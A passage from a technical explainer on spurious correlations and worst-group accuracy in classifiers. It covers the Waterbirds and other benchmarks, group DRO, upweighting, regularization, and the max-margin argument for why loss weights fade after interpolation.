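# What group reweighting and last-layer retraining reveal about unused core features

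## Core features, spurious features and the worst group

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training examples but has no bearing on what the label means. Neural networks readily learn such patterns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. It also notes that most pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show flowers too. Other names for the problem include shortcut learning and Clever Hans, both of which appear in the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).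 Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

The core feature is the property that the label stands for, such as the bird when the task is to classify photographs by kind of bird. A spurious feature, or proxy, is a property that tends to agree with the label in training without determining it, such as the scenery behind the bird. Each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature defines a group, so two labels and two kinds of scenery make four groups. The minority groups are the rare ones, in which the usual correlation does not hold.

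### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the dataset that most of this research relies on. They took photographs from a collection sorted by species, cut out each bird, and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, they put 95 percent of each class on the matching background. In the test set, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the dataset is small and a 5 percent share would leave too few mismatched images to measure performance on them reliably. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts.

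| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

The last column describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts "landbird" for every forest background and "waterbird" for every water background. It correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0 percent. It misclassifies the other 240, which make up the two minority groups. Its accuracy on the balanced test set is exactly 50 percent, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set when they report an average, which gives 95.0 percent.

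A second imaginary classifier uses only the bird and identifies 95 percent of birds correctly whatever is behind them. Its average accuracy is also 95 percent, even though the two classifiers work very differently. But worst-group accuracy, which is the test accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0 percent for the first classifier and 95 percent for the second.

Ordinary training works on the average. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the model f with the smallest mean loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. Sorted by group, the Waterbirds objective becomes

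0.730 × L(landbird, land) + 0.038 × L(landbird, water) + 0.012 × L(waterbird, land) + 0.220 × L(waterbird, water),

where each L is the mean loss within a group. A given rise in loss on waterbirds on land counts for about one sixty-second of the same rise on landbirds on land. A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way reached 97.3 percent on average, barely two points above the classifier that ignores birds, and 60.0 percent on its worst group. Sixty is still a long way from zero, so the bird had some influence on its answers.

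The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Fitting the training set perfectly, with training loss near zero, is called interpolation. Large networks do it easily, and it hides the problem because worst-group accuracy on the training data is then 100 percent.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example of how a model can get minority examples right in training and wrong in testing. The inputs contain one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 columns of random noise. The core feature alone would separate the two classes with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. But the spurious feature is on a larger scale, so a linear classifier learns it faster. Under ERM, the classifier uses the spurious feature to separate the majority examples, then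 uses the noise to memorize the minority examples, where that feature is misleading. The memorized noise doesn't help with new minority examples, so the classifier gets them wrong.

The toy case also shows why a network can come to rely on a proxy that adds no information. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) strictly defines a spurious feature as one that in training carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and in deployment carries none. Waterbirds does not quite fit this definition, because a bird's species fixes its label and the background adds nothing to a perfect reading of the bird. But a network can learn to use the background sooner, while its reading of the bird is still poor. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple nonlinear task, that stochastic gradient descent (the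 usual training algorithm) favours the shortcut.

### Three other benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature because 24.2 percent of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2.0 percent of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers produced the data. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first.

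CivilComments is a set of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender, race or religion. In the four-group version, the smallest group is 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Kirichenko and colleagues instead score their models on sixteen overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with a label, so worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

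The proxies in these three datasets are much weaker than the background in Waterbirds. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 55.1 percent of CelebA's training images, while predicting "not blond" every time would be right on 85.1 percent. Non-blond women break the correlation but are the largest group, with 71,629 images. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) lists them as a minority group, but only blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, three quarters of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, but only 7 percent of pairs have a negation. Comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic as those that don't (16.4 percent against 7.9), but most comments that mention one are not toxic.

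Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted twelve datasets by the kind of imbalance they contain. Among Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, they count only the first two as cases of spurious correlation. They put MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, meaning that some values of the attribute are rare, and CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance. So a low worst-group score on the text datasets may have little to do with the model using a proxy instead of the core feature. Even in CelebA, the worst group belongs to the rarer class, and a model can fail on blond men partly because it seldom predicts "blond".

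Some of the numbers are also noisier than they look. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so one more error in that group lowers worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels, as *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out, but researchers still use the uncorrected version to keep their results comparable.

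### Perfect and imperfect correlation

In all four datasets, some training examples break the correlation, including 240 images in Waterbirds. Researchers make the correlation perfect by leaving out the minority groups. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) uses a series of smaller Waterbirds training sets with progressively stronger correlations. At a correlation of 99 percent, 9 landbirds on water and 8 waterbirds on land remain among 1,746 images, and at 100 percent none remain.

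When the correlation between bird type and background rises from 99 to 100 percent, the minority groups become empty, so giving them more weight cannot help. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background can then give the same answer on every training image, so the data contain no evidence for preferring either. Which feature the network uses depends on things outside the labels, such as which is easier to learn and what the network learned in earlier training.

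When the correlation is imperfect, a classifier that uses only the background gets the exceptions in the training set wrong. A network can learn from these exceptions that the bird is what matters, but they don't guarantee that it will, because seventeen images, or even 240, are few enough for a large network to memorize. Experimental results with both kinds of correlation vary by dataset.

### Missing or underweighted

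When a network misclassifies waterbirds on land, two different things could be wrong with it. They are easier to state precisely if we divide the network into two parts. The feature extractor is everything before the final layer. It turns an image x into a vector φ(x), which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. The last layer is a linear map that computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

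In a simplified example, the feature vector has two entries, b and g. The entry b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer computes 1×b + 2×g and predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified. The same happens to every image whose bird and background don't match, so worst-group accuracy is 0 percent. Swapping the weights to get 2×b + 1×g classifies every image in every group correctly without changing the extractor, because b already encoded the type of bird.

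On this first diagnosis, the network contains the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. On the second, the core feature is absent. The entry b is missing or too noisy to use, so the extractor's output for a waterbird in a forest is much like its output for a landbird in a forest. Both networks make the same mistakes on the same pictures, so those mistakes don't show which diagnosis is correct.

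The two cases need very different remedies, though. A last layer can only recombine the extractor's outputs, so if b is missing from them, no choice of weights will recover it. The extractor has to change, which means training the whole network differently, on other data, or from a better starting point. If b is present, there is no need to retrain the extractor. Freezing it and fitting a new last layer on a small set of examples in which background and bird type are unrelated is enough. Kirichenko and colleagues do this in minutes on a single GPU. Methods that retrain the whole network to protect the worst group typically need several full training runs to find good settings, and some also need a group label for every training example.

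Kirichenko and colleagues write that earlier work tended to blame the quality of the learned features, and they argue that on the standard benchmarks the fault is in the last layer's weights. LaBonte and colleagues treat that claim as a hypothesis that still needs investigation, with good reason, because "the network has the core feature" can mean several things. In Waterbirds, the bird is visible in the input photograph. It may or may not be decodable, meaning that a linear classifier trained for the purpose can recover it from φ(x). Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Even if the bird is decodable, the network may not have learned it from the Waterbirds training set, since the usual models start from weights already trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. The network may also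 have learned a feature but not use it in its predictions.

The same two possibilities apply to an AI system that pursues a proxy for the goal its developers intended. If the system has no representation of the intended goal, further training has to create one, but if it already has one that does not control its behaviour, a much smaller correction might be enough.

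## Group DRO and its dependence on strong regularization

ERM gives rare groups very little weight, so the obvious remedy is to give them more. The methods described here all need a group label for every training example.

### Upweighting, subsampling and the worst group

Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1/p_g, where p_g is the fraction of training examples in its group, and averages the results (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*). On Waterbirds the weight is 1.4 for a landbird on land, 4.5 for a waterbird on water, 26 for a landbird on water and 86 for a waterbird on land, so the four groups count equally in total. Sampling each group a quarter of the time has the same effect on average. In 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while most landbirds on land don't appear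 at all.

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, less than 5 percent of the training set.

Weighting every group equally is a convention and not always the best choice. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) shows this for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercept. Weights that match the groups' shares in the test data minimize the bias of the estimate, while keeping the training shares minimizes its variance. The best weights lie between the two and converge to the test shares as the sample size goes to infinity.

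Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) fixes no weights in advance. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups have mean losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, in the order of the table above. The ERM objective is then about 0.14, the average with equal group weights is 0.375, and the group DRO objective is 0.9. Only a lower loss on waterbirds on land can bring that last number down.

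Group DRO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. Sagawa and colleagues take that set to be every mixture of the training groups. The average loss of a mixture can't exceed the loss of its worst group, so the worst mixture consists of that group alone. They prefer this set to one containing every distribution within some distance of the training data, because optimizing over implausible distributions can make models overly pessimistic.

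### The algorithm

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a rough version of the method: compute the loss of every group, train only on the group with the highest loss, and repeat. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each of the m groups. The weights sum to 1, and each training step goes as follows.

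1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters by −η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose all four group weights start at 0.25 and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. With η_q = 0.1, the weight of that image's group becomes 0.25 × exp(0.2) = 0.305. After renormalization it is 0.289, and the other three weights fall to 0.237 each.

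Because the second step multiplies each group's previous weight, the new weight depends on all the loss the group has accumulated so far. The ratio between two groups' weights is the exponential of η_q times the difference in their accumulated losses. The weights stop changing as the losses approach zero, since exp(0) = 1. The gradients also shrink, so the model stops changing too.

Training with group DRO takes less than 5 percent longer than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. If the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, the algorithm's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) improve the bound by a factor of about √m, where m is the number of groups, and prove that no algorithm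 can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. These guarantees do not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

The weights can also become concentrated on a few groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) limits this by adding emphasis only for the part of a group's weight that exceeds an equal share, and by capping the result.

### When group DRO amounts to fixed weights

For convex losses, changing the group weights during training achieves nothing that well-chosen fixed weights could not. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The larger of the two losses is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both equal 4/9. With fixed weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second, the weighted loss is also smallest at θ = 2/3. Equal weights lead to θ = 0.8, where the first group's loss is 0.64.

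Sagawa and colleagues prove the general case by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses the parameters to lower the loss and the other chooses the mixture of groups to raise it. When the losses are convex and the parameters are confined to a closed, bounded convex set, it doesn't matter who moves first. So there is a pair of choices, θ* and Q*, that neither player can improve on, and θ* minimizes the average loss under the fixed mixture Q*. But finding Q* requires solving the game. Inverse group frequency is only a guess at Q*, as equal weights were in the example.

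Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, z₁ and z₂, which can be explained by the losses at three values of a single parameter.

| Parameter | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Worst case | Average with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − w |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | w |

Group DRO selects θ*, which has the lowest worst-case loss of the three. No fixed weighting selects θ*, because either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so θ₁ or θ₂ always has a lower weighted average loss. Convex losses could not take these values if θ* lay between θ₁ and θ₂, because the loss at θ* on at least one of the two examples would then be 0.5 or less.

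It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that any local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the average loss under some fixed mixture of the groups. That point can be a maximum of the average instead of a minimum when the groups' loss curves all bend downward there. Minimizing the average can't find such a point, but neither can the usual group DRO algorithm, and downward curvature seems to be very weak when training large networks. Słowik and Bottou conclude that running such an algorithm is in practice not substantially different from minimizing the average loss under a well-chosen mixture, which would make group DRO mainly a way of finding good group weights.

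### Results at default settings

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on three of the benchmarks. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, for MultiNLI. They first trained with standard settings until the models fitted the training data, which took 300 epochs (passes through the training set) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then repeated the comparison with a much larger L2 penalty, and again with very short training. All figures below are percentages.

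| Setting | Dataset | ERM: worst group, training | ERM: worst group, test | DRO: worst group, training | DRO: worst group, test | Average test accuracy, ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
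| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

The table shows that group DRO at default settings made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. An ERM model that fits every training example has near-zero training loss in every group, so it is also close to optimal for group DRO. Its worst-group errors appear only on new examples, which neither objective includes.

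Sagawa and colleagues describe unregularized group DRO as no improvement on ERM, which is true of the other two datasets but not of Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy rose from 60.0 percent with ERM to 76.9 percent with group DRO, although both models fitted the training set perfectly. Sampling error in the test set is only about two points, too small to explain the gain. A likely reason is that the group weights had an effect earlier in training, when the losses were still large, and some of this effect lasted to the end.

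### Stronger penalties and shorter training

An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters, which makes it harder for a model to memorize individual examples. The usual value for a ResNet-50 is λ = 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and neither standard training nor group DRO could then fit the whole training set.

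With strong regularization, the choice of objective mattered a great deal. Under ERM the errors fell on the rare groups, and worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 35.7 percent. Under group DRO it stayed at 97.5 percent, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. The penalty alone made ERM worse on both image datasets, with worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds falling from 60.0 to 21.3 percent.

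To keep training stable under the stronger penalty, Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The difference between the default rows and the strong-penalty rows therefore reflects both changes. The comparison between ERM and DRO within a row does not have this problem.

Early stopping had much the same effect. After one epoch on Waterbirds, ERM had an average accuracy of 93.8 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 percent, close to the 95.0 and 0 percent of a classifier that uses only the background. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0 percent, also after one epoch.

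On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties for BERT, from 0.01 to 10. None improved worst-group accuracy, and some lowered it. Stopping after three epochs instead of twenty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 percent and barely changed ERM's. Ending training before the model fits all the training data seems to be what matters, and a penalty is only one way to do that.

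Later experiments mostly agree that group DRO depends on strong regularization. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports on a CelebA network trained with a privacy-preserving algorithm that also limits overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group widened with a looser privacy limit, a smaller L2 penalty or longer training. The gap could begin to widen very early, and worst-group test accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch, so early stopping requires a validation set to choose when to stop. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applies group DRO to classifiers already fitted to small datasets by ordinary training, with eight training images in each of the smallest groups. The weights often barely moved because the losses were already minimal.

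However, a larger penalty can lower worst-group accuracy at some learning rates. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), increasing weight decay (a close relative of the L2 penalty) from 0 to 0.1 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4 to 58.2 percent at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.3 to 49.3 percent at 0.001.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for this gap to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

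min over θ of max over g of [ (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + C/√n_g ].

The constant C is tuned. With C = 2, which worked best on the Waterbirds validation set, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then drives the smaller group's training loss about 0.23 below the larger group's if it can. The allowances would have no effect under ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change which parameters minimize it.

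The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7 to 87.8. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large on Waterbirds, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

Słowik and Bottou argue that constants of this kind are often needed for a different reason. If poor cameras took all the photographs in one group, its loss will be high for any model. Plain group DRO will then focus almost exclusively on that group, and small improvements there can come with much higher loss on the others. They propose subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone can reach.

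### Tuned comparisons with upweighting

The experiments above used a few fixed settings. For a fairer test, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM, upweighting and group DRO models over the same range of L2 penalties and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They upweighted by sampling each group with equal probability. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues ran a wider search, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and repeating each combination five times. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies from both studies, by year.

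| Dataset | ERM, 2019 | Upweighting, 2019 | Group DRO, 2019 | ERM, 2021 | Upweighting, 2021 | Group DRO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

In the 2019 results, upweighting came close to group DRO on the two image datasets but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized the rare group at the cost of the others. On MultiNLI, an entailment pair with a negation word gets 44 times the weight of one without. Idrissi and colleagues got slightly better results from upweighting on MultiNLI, but it still trailed group DRO by 8.4 points. They conjecture that balancing is too blunt for this dataset because negation words help with only a small share of the examples, whereas group DRO can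 settle on milder weights.

The wider search changed ERM's results more. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7 to 85.5 percent, and group DRO's lead shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6, less than the variation between runs. On CelebA the lead fell from 41.1 points to 7.2. Most of group DRO's original advantage on the image datasets therefore came from comparing it with a weak version of ERM. Its lead on MultiNLI remained about 10 points, but the proxy there is weak.

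The wider search gives a more mixed picture of regularization. On Waterbirds, group DRO did best with the largest penalty tested, 1.0, and six epochs of training, while ERM did best with a penalty of 0.001 and about 257 epochs. But when Idrissi and colleagues fixed the penalty at 0.0001 and did not use early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 9.4 for ERM, leaving group DRO still about six points ahead.

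All of these results depend on group labels. Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points. The labels used in training can be somewhat inaccurate, though. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO trained on the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9 percent accuracy on the worst of the four original groups. It reached 86.7 percent when trained on the correct groups, and ERM reached 37.8 percent.

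### Features or weights

Group DRO changes every layer of the network, so a higher worst-group accuracy could come from a better extractor or only from better last-layer weights.

With early stopping after one epoch on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 86.0 percent accuracy on the worst group. One epoch is only about 38 gradient steps at the batch size of 128 that Sagawa and colleagues used. A network is unlikely to learn to recognize waterbirds from scratch in so few steps, so the pretrained weights probably already contained much of what it needed. But those steps changed both the feature extractor and the last layer, and separating their effects requires holding one of them fixed.

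## Why loss weights stop mattering once the training set is fitted

Once a network fits its training set, the losses of the rare groups are close to zero, so multiplying them by a weight, as upweighting and group DRO do, changes almost nothing. This explains why the weights stop having an effect late in training, but not why they have so little effect on the final fit. A large network can fit the same images in many ways, so one might expect training with a weight of 86 on every waterbird on land to produce a different fit from training without it.

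### The maximum-margin separator

A linear classifier gives an input x the score θ·x and predicts the sign of that score. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the margin of an example is y(θ·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, or cross-entropy loss for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)). For margins above about 3, it is nearly the same as e^(−margin).

If the training data are separable, some θ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling that θ doubles every margin and lowers every example's loss, so no finite θ minimizes the loss. Gradient descent keeps making θ longer while its direction converges. The predictions depend only on the direction, because the length of θ doesn't change the sign of any score.

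As θ grows, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the total loss. An example with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a margin of 20. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the direction of θ approaches the maximum-margin separator. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a θ of length 1. Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence for linear classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, took the proof as a reason to doubt that loss weights have much effect in deep networks.

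Loss weights may stop mattering once the training set is fitted because the maximum-margin separator depends only on where the examples lie. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this by treating a weight of 9 on an example as nine copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie in the same place, so the separator doesn't move. Under the exponential loss, 9e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 2.2)), so a weight of 9 has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the margin m, which is a lot when the margin is 3 and hardly anything when it is 300.

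### An example with two points

A simple case is a training set with a negative example at x = −1 and a positive example at x = 2. The classifier's score is wx + b, so its prediction switches at the threshold x = −b/w. An L2 penalty applies to both w and the bias b. The margins are w − b for the negative example and 2w + b for the positive one. The smallest w² + b² that makes both margins at least 1 occurs at w = 2/3 and b = −1/3. This puts the maximum-margin threshold at 0.5, halfway between the points, and training without a penalty approaches it whatever positive loss weights the two examples have.

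A very strong L2 penalty gives a different result because it holds w and b close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. Each example then pushes (w, b) in a fixed direction, (1, −1) for the negative example and (2, 1) for the positive one, with a force proportional to its weight. With equal weights the pushes add up to (3, 0), and the threshold is 0. Extra weight on either example moves the threshold away from it. A weight of 9 on the negative example changes the sum to (11, −8) and the threshold to 8/11, or about 0.73. A weight of 9 on the positive example changes the sum to (19, 8) and the threshold to −8/19, or about −0.42.

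The table compares these thresholds with those of unpenalized training that starts from zero, both when the two margins average 10 and in the limit.

| Weights, negative : positive | Very strong L2 penalty | No penalty, average margin 10 | No penalty, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 1 : 9 | −0.42 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

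The classifier approaches the limit very slowly. Without a penalty, the difference between the two margins settles at a constant set by the weights, while the margins themselves keep growing. With weights of 1 to 9, the threshold is 0.23 at an average margin of 10 and would be 0.47 at an average margin of 100. But margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at a fixed learning rate, getting from 10 to 100 would take roughly e^90 times as many steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect of the weights fades within a training run of realistic length.

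### Weights in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton's main experiment used 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network under 17 different weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, and tracked the share of test images that the network labelled "dog". Early in training, this share followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, it had no clear relation to them. Test accuracy was between 80 and 85 percent throughout.

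Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 percent for networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which smooths out chance differences. Still, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands seems to affect the predicted labels about as little as changing the random seed.

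The effect of loss weights fades slowly in large models too. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the predictions of the most heavily weighted BERT models took more than 100 epochs to stabilize. So weights can still have an effect when an ordinary training run ends.

The weights might have had little effect only because cats and dogs are distinct classes, which makes the ideal classifier the same whatever the weights. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels. This made the classes overlap, so the weights should have affected the ideal classifier. But the network fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights still made no meaningful difference.

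An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the loss weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, did not. Both are common remedies for overfitting, but only the L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, and their growth leads to the maximum-margin separator. A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, still responded to the loss weights after 1,000 epochs. The response disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalization. They could not explain why, since the last layer's weights grew large either way.

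They found the role of the L2 penalty perplexing. Someone who gives a class a weight of 10 presumably wants it to count ten times as much, but how much it counts depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the classes.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three random seeds per setting. The effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. The same L2 penalty of 0.001 restored some of it when the classes were balanced. People most want to use weights when classes are imbalanced, but when one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, neither the weights alone nor the weights with this mild penalty corrected the imbalance.

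### What later proofs assume

These experiments weighted classes, and none involved a spurious feature. The later proofs apply to any weights on examples, but they require strong assumptions.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, start with linear classifiers, separable data and weights that all lie between 1/M and M for some constant M. They prove that the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most of the order of

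(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* log t),

where n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, and w is the list of weights, scaled to sum to 1. The list p* gives each example's share in the maximum-margin solution, and KL measures how far w is from p*. The weights change the numerator, and so the speed, but the whole expression goes to zero regardless. In the two-point example p* is 0.8 for the negative point and 0.2 for the positive one. That is why the weights of 4 to 1 in the table give a threshold of 0.5 from the very first step.

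If the data are not separable, the weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues split the data into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part that it can't. On the second part, the weighted loss has a unique finite minimum whose position depends on the weights.

The result for neural networks requires that the loss has an exponential tail, that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, and that the network separates the data at some point in training. A network of ReLU units without bias terms satisfies the third condition. Under these conditions, as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the network's smallest margin (measured with the parameters scaled to length 1) approaches the largest possible value for that network, whatever the loss weights. This is weaker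 than the linear result, because two networks with the same smallest margin can still make different predictions on new inputs.

The weights in those proofs are constant, whereas group DRO changes its weights at every step. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) covers both cases. Zhai, Dan and colleagues define generalized reweighting as any procedure that assigns each example a weight at each step and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. They assume that each weight converges to a positive number.

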